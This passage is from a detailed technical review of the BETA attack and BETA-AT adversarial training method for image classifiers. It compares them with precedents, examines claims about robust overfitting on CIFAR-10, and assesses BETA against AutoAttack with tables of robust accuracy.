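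MMA training keeps the misalignment that BETA removes. With ten classes, $S$ reaches zero when all nine margins are −2.20, so the search can stop at an image that the classifier still gets right with some confidence. The game is also essentially zero-sum, since the attacker minimises the same distance that the defender tries to increase.

A closer precedent is the work of Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained more than 150 networks and varied the attacker's loss and the defender's loss separately. One combination used a margin loss for the attacker and cross-entropy for the defender. BETA-AT uses the same pair of objectives but adds a separate search for every class.

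They found that this combination led to gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead weak attacks while stronger attacks still succeed. The effect can be large. In the same study, one network trained with another method, MART, kept 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. A good PGD score for a network trained on margin attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

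*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) used a margin loss to generate attacks in single-step training, where the attacker takes one gradient step per image. Plots of the loss around a CIFAR-10 image suggested that the margin loss helps single-step training more than multi-step training. Guided Adversarial Training, proposed by Sriramanan and colleagues in 2020, is a weaker precedent. It rewards the attack for moving the network's output away from the output on the clean image, and the defender penalises the same movement. A companion attack for testing networks combines this reward with a margin between probabilities.

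Targeted attacks were also familiar in training. According to Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted paper, by 2019 it was usual on ImageNet to train against attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. None of these methods searches every wrong class for the largest margin and trains on the example that attains it, so the narrow claim in *A message to the AC* holds, but Proposition 1 doesn't require this kind of search. The authors also remarked more broadly that researchers had kept using surrogates in the training phase "for the past decade", which overlooks the experiments of 2020 and 2022.

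### Players with different goals

The idea that attacker and defender need not be exact opponents came from research on spam. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, studied games between a classifier and an adversary whose costs are "not necessarily antagonistic". Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, corrected a flawed theorem from that paper and extended the approach. In their example, a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam without blocking genuine messages. Because these aims are not exact opposites, a defender who assumes the worst possible attack may be too pessimistic.

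Each player in these games has its own loss, weights for individual messages and penalty. Brückner and colleagues start from flat losses, as Robey and colleagues do. The filter's loss is 1 for a wrong answer, and the sender's loss is 1 whenever the filter blocks a message, whether or not it is spam. Brückner and colleagues then replace both losses with smooth functions. Both players move at the same time, and the paper identifies conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium.

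In a 2011 paper, Brückner and Scheffer modelled a game in which the filter moves first and the sender responds. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, describe this game as a bilevel problem with the classifier in the upper level. Robey and colleagues use the same structure but don't cite this line of work.

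But their reason for separating the objectives is different. A spammer wants something other than the filter's failure. In adversarial training, the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid, and the objectives differ only because the classification error is flat.

The spam literature also addresses what the defender should assume when several attacks are equally good for the attacker, which the newer formulation leaves open. Benfield and colleagues assume the attack that is worst for the defender. In the ten-class example with a trainable parameter, perturbations with different cross-entropies tie for the largest margin when the parameter equals 1, and BETA-AT's objective doesn't specify which of them to use.

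Adversarial training for images also had a bilevel formulation, which Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed to justify Fast AT, a single-step training method that needs little compute. Robey and colleagues explain that this formulation replaces the attacker's objective with a linear approximation, so that its solutions coincide with the steps of Fast AT.

Robey and colleagues call this formulation "pseudo-bilevel". In a true bilevel problem, the weights alone determine the attacker's objective, but in Zhang and colleagues' version, the objective also depends on a random starting point and changes at every iteration. This distinction is fair for the problems as stated, but the algorithms differ less, since BETA also starts from random points and may return a different perturbation each time.

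### The reflected loss

The nearest relative of BETA-AT appeared at NeurIPS in 2023, the conference to which Robey and colleagues had submitted their own paper that year. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, make the same complaint that the attacker maximises an upper bound on the error. They work with two classes. If $z$ is the correct class's lead, cross-entropy is $\ell(z) = \ln(1+e^{-z})$. They leave the defender with this loss and give the attacker its reflection through the origin:

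$$\ell_-(z) = -\ell(-z) = -\ln(1+e^{z}).$$

This function is always below the 0-1 loss, so the attacker maximises a lower bound on that loss. The spam researchers had already used it with the sign reversed. Brückner and colleagues recommended pairing a loss with its "opposite" as one way to guarantee a unique equilibrium. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives its adversary the same function.

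It isn't obvious why reflection should help. With two classes, the perturbation that minimises $z$ maximises both functions, so a perfect attacker would gain nothing from reflection. Any benefit must come from how an imperfect search proceeds, or from what one can prove about it.

The slope of cross-entropy equals the wrong class's probability in magnitude, while the slope of the reflected loss equals the correct class's probability. When the correct class's logit is 10 higher, these are about 0.00005 and 0.99995. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient therefore takes tiny steps under cross-entropy and nearly full-size steps under the reflected loss. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign takes the same steps under both.

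Mianjy and Arora found this pattern with a small, ordinarily trained network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The one-step sign attack produced an error rate of 23.6% with either loss, and a repeated sign attack produced 28.6%. PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget, which uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, produced 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. Reflection thus fixes the same vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein fixed by dividing the logits. BETA's margin also avoids the problem because its slope in $z$ is constant.

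The gain in the proof comes from the shape of the reflected loss. It is concave in $z$, which means that a small slope leaves little room for improvement. Under cross-entropy, a small slope may be the start of a long climb. Mianjy and Arora use this to prove that PGD makes progress on two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative signals instead of blocking them. Let $p^*$ be the wrong class's probability under the best perturbation and $p$ its probability under the one that PGD finds. After $T$ sufficiently small steps of size $\eta$ with an $\ell_2$ budget $\nu$,

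$$p^* \le 2p + \frac{4\nu^2}{\eta T}.$$

The result requires that some perturbation fools the network by a large enough margin. As stated, it doesn't guarantee that PGD will also fool the network. If $p^*$ is 0.9, a long run guarantees only that $p$ is close to 0.45 or higher. An inequality in the proof gives a stronger guarantee. If the best perturbation puts the wrong class ahead by more than about 1.76, enough steps must produce a misclassification.

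A second theorem covers the whole training process. If a flat boundary separates the two classes with a gap $\gamma$ larger than the attack budget $\nu$, training brings the share of inputs that an attacker can fool by a set margin below $2\epsilon$, for any chosen $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is small, the number of training steps needed is proportional to $1/((\gamma-\nu)^2\epsilon^2)$. The theorem holds for any network width and any bounded starting weights. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that classifying such data doesn't require a neural network, but Robey and colleagues prove nothing comparable for BETA-AT.

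### More than two classes

Mianjy and Arora left the extension to many classes open. Their simple version targets the wrong class with the highest current logit, and they show how this can fail. Suppose the logits are $2x_1$, $x_1$ and $10x_2$ at the point $(1, 0)$, with class 1 correct and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3. Class 2 has the higher logit of the two wrong classes, but no perturbation within the budget can raise it above class 1's. Class 3 has a logit of 0 at the original point but the highest logit at $(1, 0.3)$, where the logits are 2, 1 and 3. BETA finds this attack because it searches both wrong classes.

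In training, the simple version with the reflected loss made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget and 16 attack steps, robust accuracy was 48.8% with the reflected loss and 48.9% without it. Mianjy and Arora concluded that adversarial training doesn't always need a stronger attack to succeed. They trained for only 20 passes through the data, so they didn't test what happens late in a long run.

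They ended by asking for a simple, principled lower bound on the error for more than two classes. Robey and colleagues derived an objective that suits the attacker better than such a bound, because its exact maximiser also maximises the classification error for any number of classes. Brückner and colleagues had approximated both players' flat losses, but Robey and colleagues approximate only the defender's. The derivation is short, and in *A message to the AC* the authors agreed with a reviewer that Proposition 1 is straightforward and unsurprising.

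The claim about robust overfitting goes further than any of these precedents. Robey and colleagues wrote that earlier work had mostly proposed heuristics to reduce the problem, whereas they attributed it to the zero-sum surrogate objective.

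## Does the reformulation remove robust overfitting?

In the only experiment that tests whether the reformulation removes robust overfitting, BETA-AT loses almost no robustness late in training, while standard adversarial training loses several percentage points. The experiment covers a single small network on CIFAR-10, and there appears to be no independent replication. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of cross-entropy, but this explanation is less well supported than the measurement. Robust overfitting also occurs with two classes, where BETA-AT and standard adversarial training minimise the same function, and other researchers have prevented it with attackers that still maximised cross-entropy.

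### Robustness that peaks and then falls

Practitioners usually train an ordinary image classifier for as long as they can, because its test performance tends to keep improving. Rice and colleagues found that prolonged adversarial training instead makes test performance under attack worse. In their main CIFAR-10 run, with a budget of 8/255, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and again after 150. The error rate on test images under PGD-10 reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

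On every dataset they tried, the final network was less robust than an earlier one from the same run:

| Dataset | Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The final ImageNet figure is rough, with a spread of about 9 points over the last five epochs. Under $\ell_2$ budgets, the rise ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet.

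The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the most robust epoch. Its results also cast doubt on the field's progress. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, an apparent advance on standard adversarial training, but standard adversarial training with early stopping reaches 43.2%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer methods. They chose the stopping point using the test set, so their best figures are slightly optimistic.

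They also tried penalties on large weights, two ways of altering the training images, and networks of different sizes. None of these worked better than early stopping alone. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made robustness decline more smoothly, but from a lower peak. The only partial exception was training with extra unlabelled images, which produced more robust networks at some epochs but made results vary widely from one epoch to the next.

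### The BETA-AT experiment

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an attack step size of 2/255, and plotted its accuracy under PGD-20 throughout training. With standard adversarial training, robust test accuracy jumps when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, and then declines. With BETA-AT, it stays roughly level.

They also tested two sets of weights from each run. The "best" set did best on held-out validation images, and the "last" set comes from the end of training. Each cell below gives robust accuracy in per cent for the best weights and then the last. APGD is Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD, and the final column gives each set's lowest score in the row.

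| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-40 | APGD | BETA, 10 steps | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD-10) | 46.74 → 39.90 | 45.91 → 39.45 | 44.36 → 42.62 | 43.64 → 40.21 | 43.64 → 39.45 |
| TRADES | 47.85 → 42.31 | 47.76 → 42.92 | 43.34 → 41.33 | 44.31 → 40.97 | 43.34 → 40.97 |
| MART | 49.08 → 41.12 | 48.41 → 41.55 | 45.00 → 42.90 | 44.81 → 41.22 | 44.81 → 41.12 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 44.02 → 43.22 | 43.94 → 42.56 | 41.44 → 41.02 | 42.62 → 42.61 | 41.44 → 41.02 |
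| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 45.67 → 45.39 | 45.22 → 45.00 | 44.32 → 44.12 | 44.54 → 44.36 | 44.32 → 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 49.96 → 48.67 | 49.20 → 48.70 | 45.27 → 45.25 | 46.91 → 45.90 | 45.27 → 45.25 |

Under PGD-10, standard training loses 6.8 points between the best and last weights, while ten-step BETA-AT loses 0.3. The difference is much smaller under APGD, where standard training loses only 1.7 points and finishes 1.5 points behind BETA-AT, compared with 5.5 under PGD-10.

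But APGD overstates the robustness of the last standard network. It left 42.62% of images correctly classified, while PGD-40 left 39.45%, so APGD missed adversarial examples for at least 3% of the images. An attack can overstate robustness but not understate it, so the lowest score in a row is the best available estimate. By that measure, standard training loses 4.2 points, ten-step BETA-AT loses 0.2, and BETA-AT finishes 4.7 points ahead.

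With the best weights, ten-step BETA-AT leads by only 0.7 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.5 points because the test set has 10,000 images. Anyone who can stop early therefore gains little from BETA-AT with the same number of steps per search. The 20-step version does better, at 45.27%, but it needs about twice as much computation again and is less accurate on clean images, at 82.1% compared with 85.4%. It also loses more than a point under two of the four attacks, so "eliminates" is a slight exaggeration.

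The experiment also includes training against a single-step attack, for which accuracy under PGD-10 falls from 42.64% to 1.49%. This collapse is "catastrophic overfitting", which Rice and colleagues distinguish from robust overfitting.

### A low baseline and a single run

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained a close relative of ResNet-18 with PGD-10 on the same data and budget. Their best weights reached 52.51% under PGD-20, nearly six points above the 46.74% that Robey and colleagues report for standard training under the weaker PGD-10. The starting level in Robey and colleagues' study therefore looks low, but the decline that follows is of a normal size, since Wang and colleagues' network fell by 6.3 points, to 46.20%. The change in accuracy on clean images also differed between the studies, with a fall from 83.71% to 83.21% in one and a rise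 from 81.61% to 84.67% in the other.

A comparison between two attackers can be fair if both use the same mediocre training recipe, but the results don't show whether the benefit would remain with a better recipe. The early-stopped standard network of Wang and colleagues had 47.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, the usual test of robustness. None of the BETA-AT networks can match that, because weaker attacks had already reduced the accuracy of every one to 45.27% or lower.

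Robey and colleagues ran AutoAttack on nine published networks but report no AutoAttack score for their own. The omission matters because Gowal and colleagues had found gradient masking in networks trained on margin attacks.

Reviewers raised several of these points in 2023. According to *A message to the AC*, they asked for experiments on larger networks and on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The authors answered that well-known papers, including those on TRADES and MART, had used similar experiments, and asked whether there was any reason to expect a different result on a larger network. When one reviewer asked about the missing error bars, the authors replied that the seminal papers in the field don't have them either.

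These replies show that the experiments followed the field's usual practice, but claiming to have removed robust overfitting requires more evidence than proposing a new training method does. Rice and colleagues had demonstrated the problem on four datasets. With only one run per method, we can't tell how much the 0.2-point decline would vary between runs.

Another reviewer observed that standard training seemed to beat BETA-AT simply by stopping early. The authors replied that the last weights are more informative about the optimisation problem than the best ones, and that early stopping needs validation data, which may not be available. These are reasonable grounds for caring about the last weights, but the authors also claimed, wrongly, that theirs was the first algorithm to perform strongly at the end of training. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2020, drops only from 50.09%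 accuracy with its best weights to 49.85% with its last under AutoAttack in tests by Wang and colleagues.

Robey and his coauthors also stressed that they had shown empirically, but not proved, that the reformulation eliminates robust overfitting. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the claim.

### Can a misaligned attacker explain the decline?

Robey and colleagues say it "should not be surprising" that standard adversarial training overfits, because its attacker doesn't maximise the classification error. But robust overfitting is a growing gap in robust error between training and test images, which their theory doesn't explain. Proposition 1 concerns one classifier and one image, and applies whether or not that image was in the training set. An attacker that doesn't maximise classification error would miss adversarial examples in both sets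 from the start of training.

The timing is also wrong, because misalignment on the training set should become rarer just as overfitting gets worse. Training lowers the loss on attacked training images, so fewer of them reach the $\ln 2$ that misalignment requires. After 1,000 epochs, the standard network of Wang and colleagues correctly classified 94.67% of its training images under attack. This argument is suggestive rather than conclusive, because PGD doesn't always find the maximum loss.

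The results of Robey and colleagues point the same way. With standard training, BETA lowers accuracy by 2.3 points more than PGD-40 on the best weights, but by 0.8 points less on the last weights. Between the best and last weights, BETA's advantage also shrinks from 3.5 points to 2.0 for TRADES and from 3.6 to 0.3 for MART. If the cross-entropy attacker's blind spot were driving the decline, one would expect the advantage of a margin attack like BETA to grow as the network overfits. These scores come from single runs on test images, and the two attacks take different numbers of steps, but BETA loses ground to PGD-40 under all three training methods.

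BETA-AT could still reduce overfitting for some other reason. It increases the amount of searching as well as changing the objective, and the extra searching may produce perturbations that are harder for the network to memorise.

### Overfitting after the learning rate drops

Wang and colleagues also treat training as a game, but they attribute robust overfitting to a sudden change in the balance between the players. They trained with PGD-10 for up to 1,000 epochs, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. When they left the learning rate at 0.1, robust overfitting never appeared. When they moved the cut to a different epoch, robust overfitting began right after it. The attacker maximised cross-entropy in all of these runs, so that alone is not enough to cause robust overfitting.

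Keeping the learning rate high isn't a good remedy, though, because cutting it also produces the jump to peak robustness. Rice and colleagues found that gentler schedules give a lower peak.

The proposed mechanism involves non-robust features, the useful patterns that an attacker can reverse within the budget. Suppose an attack adds a faint cat-like pattern to a training photograph of a dog. At a high learning rate, the network can't fit such details and may classify the photograph as a cat. At a lower rate, it can fit them, and it memorises that the photograph with the cat-like pattern is a dog. It thereby learns that a cat-like pattern can indicate a dog. At test time, an attacker can make the network classify a photograph of a cat as a dog by adding more of the cat-like pattern, which is easier than finding a convincing dog-like one.

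In one of several tests, Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that the network got wrong at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions of it. The later versions got fewer than 25% of these images right when the learning rate stayed constant, but most of them right after it was cut, as one would expect if the network had memorised them.

The mechanism also predicts a link between training errors before the cut and test errors after it, which a general explanation of overfitting wouldn't predict. If the network often mistook dogs for cats in the training set before the cut, it should mistake cats for dogs more often in the test set afterwards. The correlation between these two kinds of error rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one.

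Both the model trainer and the attacker affected how severe the decline was. Dividing the learning rate by a larger number, up to 20, made overfitting steadily worse. Overfitting also worsened as the attacker's budget rose from zero to about 10/255, then eased as the budget rose further. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak attack adds few non-robust features for the network to memorise, while a very strong one adds more than it can fit.

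Their remedy, ReBAT, makes a smaller cut to the learning rate and penalises the network for departing from the predictions of a running average of its past weights. A variant called ReBAT++ also gives the attacker a larger budget after the cut. Both still generate their attacks by running PGD on cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Method | Best weights | Last weights |
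|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| Weight averaging alone | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.82% | 49.37% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09% | 49.85% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% |
| ReBAT++ | 51.49% | 51.39% |

On a much larger network, standard training fell from 51.94% with its best weights to 45.87% with its last, while ReBAT went from 54.78% to 54.80%. On CIFAR-100, standard training fell from 24.84% to 19.80% and ReBAT from 27.60% to 27.29%. The evidence for ReBAT is broader than the evidence for BETA-AT, and ReBAT scored higher than standard training with both the best and the last weights.

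ReBAT shows that robust overfitting can be stopped without changing the attacker's objective, but changing it might still help. A cut in the learning rate is one trigger of the overfitting, and the attack's properties may determine how severe it becomes. If BETA's perturbations are harder to memorise, Wang and colleagues' theory could explain why BETA-AT's accuracy held up after epoch 100. This is only a conjecture, and Wang and colleagues strengthened the attack by raising its budget and number of steps, whereas BETA searches harder within the same budget.

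### Labels, memorisation and flat minima

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, also blame a surrogate loss, but the one the defender minimises. They distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help the network separate cars and trucks from birds and frogs, but in a photograph of a car they also raise the score for "truck". The usual training label assigns 1 to "car" and 0 to every other class, so cross-entropy penalises the higher "truck" score. Once the loss is low, the easiest way for the network to lower it further is to stop relying on wheels.

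To measure this, Wei and colleagues recorded how much each internal feature contributes to the correct class's score, averaged these contributions over the attacked test images in each class, and compared the averages between classes. The similarity between classes rose until the network reached peak robustness at epoch 108 of 200, and was much lower at the end of training. In one example, the best network attends to a whole car, including its wheel, while the last attends only to the roof and misclassifies the attacked image.

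Softer labels should then help, because they assign some probability to related classes. When Wei and colleagues used distillation, which trains a network partly on another network's output probabilities, the network used shared features to a similar extent with its best and last weights, and the decline was much smaller. Still, the fading of shared features could accompany overfitting without causing it. The main support for a causal link is a proof for a simplified model of the data.

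BETA-AT keeps the same labels and loss for the defender. If Wei and colleagues are right about the cause of robust overfitting, BETA-AT does not remove that cause, and something else must explain its flat curve.

Other researchers have studied the shape of the loss around the trained weights. As a network overfits, small changes to its weights begin to raise the loss sharply. Adversarial weight perturbation, the 2020 method, counters this by favouring weights in flatter regions. Strong image augmentation instead disrupts small-scale patterns in the data that a network might memorise. Wang and colleagues interpret all these remedies as ways of restoring the balance between the players.

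These explanations overlap, since a network that memorises individual images needs complicated boundaries and tends to sit in a sharp region of the loss. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) summarises the research and lists sharp loss landscapes and the memorisation of non-robust examples as the key factors, but does not include the attacker's objective.

### Robust overfitting with two classes

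The misalignment does not arise with two classes, so it cannot explain robust overfitting in that case. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, found robust overfitting in a very simple two-class setting. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 synthetic examples with 8,000 random features each. A fixed linear rule determined every label, so the classifier had no labelling errors to memorise. The attacker had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1.

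For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and labels $y$ of 1 or −1, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. The attacker shifts every feature by the full budget in whichever direction hurts, which gives a loss of

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x \,+\, \epsilon\|\theta\|_1}\big),$$

where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. There is no search to go wrong, yet training to convergence gave a higher robust error on new data than stopping early or penalising large weights. Donhauser and colleagues also derived theoretical results for very large problems in which the penalised classifier is again more robust.

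They explain the effect using linear regression, where the fitted weights have a useful part, along the true rule, and a stray part, in irrelevant directions. Suppose the true rule has length 1, and a fit that passes through every training point has useful and stray parts of length 0.5 each. Its ordinary squared error is 0.50, and by their formula its error under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.4 is 0.77. Shrinking all the weights by a fifth, so that the fit no longer matches the training data, raises the ordinary error slightly to 0.52 but lowers the error under attack to 0.73. The attacker exploits only the stray part, so reducing it is worth a small loss of accuracy.

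This result contradicts the suggestion by Robey and colleagues that a correct formulation "is enough to solve" robust overfitting, because their formulation changes nothing in this two-class problem and the overfitting remains. It doesn't rule out that misalignment also contributes when there are ten classes, and a linear model may overfit for different reasons than a deep network does. The result also limits the explanation of Wei and colleagues, because a feature shared by both classes can't help to distinguish them from others when there are only two.

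Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, for two classes, infinitely many deep networks can make the worst-case surrogate loss on the training data as small as desired and still be robust on new data. The theorem requires well-separated classes, good-quality data and a small budget. Shi and colleagues cite a separation of 0.212 for CIFAR-10, far above the usual budget of about 0.031. If the rule to learn is smooth enough, the network needs only about as many parameters as there are training examples.

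The proof constructs these networks but doesn't show that training would find them. Together with the linear example, it suggests that the surrogate objective permits both good and bad solutions. Which one a run reaches would then depend on the learning rate, regularisation and stopping time.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The test that needs the least compute would use a two-class image task, such as classifying photographs of cats and dogs. With two classes, BETA with sign steps is practically the same attack as PGD, so one could run ordinary adversarial training and check whether robust accuracy falls late in training. If it fell as it does with ten classes, BETA-AT could not prevent the decline. If it didn't, explanations that depend on having several classes would gain support, including misalignment and the loss of shared features. No one appears to have published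 this test for an adversarially trained deep network.

With ten classes, the main task is to separate the attacker's objective from the amount of searching. Four training runs would do it:

- cross-entropy with one search of ten steps, which is standard training
- cross-entropy with nine searches, keeping the perturbation with the highest loss
- the largest margin with one search of ten steps
- the margin of each wrong class with its own search, which is BETA-AT

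If the margin objective prevents robust overfitting, both runs that use it should avoid the decline in robust accuracy. If the additional searching prevents it, the runs with nine searches should avoid the decline whichever loss they use. The running-time comparison by Robey and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because it never gives PGD as many steps as BETA-AT.

A small research group could repeat all four runs several times and score them with AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues needed about three and a half days on one consumer graphics card for 1,000 epochs of standard training. At that speed, a 200-epoch run takes about 17 hours, and the same run with BETA-AT takes about six days.

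## Does BETA measure robustness more accurately?

The published results don't show that BETA measures robustness more accurately. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, its estimates of robust accuracy are never lower than AutoAttack's and at most 0.17 points higher. APGD-T, a targeted attack that forms part of AutoAttack, equals or slightly beats BETA on all nine with the same number of steps. BETA is simple and effective, and it needs much less computation than AutoAttack when there are only ten classes.

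### Why the lowest score is the best estimate

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of images that no perturbation within the budget can make it misclassify. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers estimate it by attacking the network. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe, so the estimate can be too high but never too low. If one attack leaves 7,100 of 10,000 images correctly classified and another leaves 7,060, the true number is at most 7,060. It is lower if the first attack succeeded on any images where the second failed.

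Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for individual images, that no allowed perturbation can fool the network. This bound is often far too low unless the network was trained for certification. For one such network on the public leaderboard RobustBench, the proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and the accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly. More accurate networks rarely have such a tight lower bound, so the best available estimate of their robustness is the lowest accuracy found by any attack.

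### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without any tuning for the network under test. Its four parts are:

- **APGD-CE** maximises cross-entropy for 100 steps with an improved version of PGD. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, the program halves it if progress has stalled and continues from the best point so far.
- **APGD-T** uses the same search for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes, with a rescaled margin as its objective.
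- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction to a given class, again with nine classes and 100 steps each.
- **Square Attack** tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches and uses no gradients.

If $f_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest logit, the objective of APGD-T for wrong class $j$ is

$$\frac{M_j}{f_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_{(3)} + f_{(4)}\big)}.$$

For the cat photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for the rest, the value for dog is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten does not change this value.

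Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one. In 2026, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* described it as a popular benchmark.

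The organisers of RobustBench run AutoAttack on each network themselves. They also list the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved and rank the networks by it. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network under the usual budget of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classified 93.68% of clean images correctly. It was a very large network, WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best network in the BETA study, trained with 50 million synthetic images, was fifth at 70.69%.

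### The comparison on nine networks

Robey and colleagues attacked nine networks from the leaderboard with BETA, using 30 steps per class, one random start and the RMSprop optimiser. They also ran APGD-T with 30 steps and AutoAttack with default settings. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network | BETA | APGD-T | AutoAttack | BETA minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 70.78 | 70.75 | 70.69 | 0.09 |
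| WideResNet-28-10 | 67.37 | 67.33 | 67.31 | 0.06 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.75 | 66.71 | 66.58 | 0.17 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.27 | 66.26 | 66.11 | 0.16 |
| WideResNet-A4 | 65.88 | 65.88 | 65.79 | 0.09 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 64.73 | 64.71 | 64.64 | 0.09 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.36 | 64.27 | 64.25 | 0.11 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.58 | 63.45 | 63.44 | 0.14 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 63.38 | 63.37 | 63.35 | 0.03 |

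Assuming the evaluation used all 10,000 test images, BETA left between 3 and 17 more images unbroken than AutoAttack. That is close enough for most purposes, and BETA ranks the nine networks in the same order. But AutoAttack's estimate is lower for every network, so it is more accurate. APGD-T also beats BETA on eight networks, by at most 13 images, and ties on the ninth.

The abstract states that BETA "matches and in some cases outperforms state-of-the-art attacks". This table supports only the claim that BETA matches them. The experiment on robust overfitting gives some support to the claim that it outperforms them, but that experiment compared BETA only with APGD. BETA reduced accuracy more than APGD did on six of the eight sets of weights from other training methods, but less on all six sets from BETA-AT.

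For five of the nine networks, RobustBench lists a best known accuracy slightly below AutoAttack's. In each case, the people who trained the network had combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, a 2019 attack that is almost the same program as BETA. The combination broke between one and six more images than AutoAttack alone. Searching every class for the largest margin can therefore break a few images that AutoAttack misses, although BETA's short runs didn't beat AutoAttack.

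### Is BETA five times faster?

Robey and colleagues timed BETA and AutoAttack on these networks and found BETA 5.11 times faster on average. Elsewhere in the paper they call BETA "roughly five times as effective as AutoAttack", presumably referring to the same measurement.

Counting the work per image helps to explain the difference. These are the totals for an image that resists every attack, with ten classes:

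| Attack | Gradient steps | Additional forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| BETA, 30 steps | 9 × 30 = 270 | none |
| APGD-T, 30 steps | 9 × 30 = 270 | none |
| AutoAttack | 100 + 900 + 900 = 1,900 | 5,000 |

A gradient step takes at least one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. BETA therefore needs about 540 passes and AutoAttack at least 8,800, or 16 times as many. The measured difference is smaller, probably in part because AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one of its component attacks makes the network misclassify that image.

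Robey and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack has an unfair advantage because it uses 100 steps and five restarts. Croce and Hein mention five restarts in their introduction, but the configuration they later describe runs APGD-CE once and the other two gradient attacks once for each target class.

AutoAttack uses much more computation than BETA, but on ordinary networks much of it makes little difference to the result. On the CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues, APGD-T alone left 53.43% of images correctly classified, and all four attacks together left 53.42%. The other three attacks are mainly for testing unusual defences, and anyone willing to do without them could save time by running APGD-T alone.

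A fair test of BETA's objective would give each attack the same number of passes, and the comparison with APGD-T comes close. Both attacks took 30 steps per target class, which makes 270 gradient steps each if APGD-T used its normal nine targets. APGD-T was at least as strong as BETA on every network.

When a reviewer asked about APGD-T's running time, the authors replied in *A message to the AC* that BETA was more than 4.5 times faster. They didn't give the settings, and the claim isn't in the published paper. It is hard to reconcile with the step counts, because APGD-T would need 3.3 times as many gradient steps as BETA if it ran for 100 steps per class, and the same number if it ran for 30. The two speed claims together also imply that APGD-T takes at least 88% as long as all of AutoAttack, although it accounts for fewer than half of AutoAttack's gradient steps. Perhaps the authors timed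 a longer version of APGD-T or a slow implementation.

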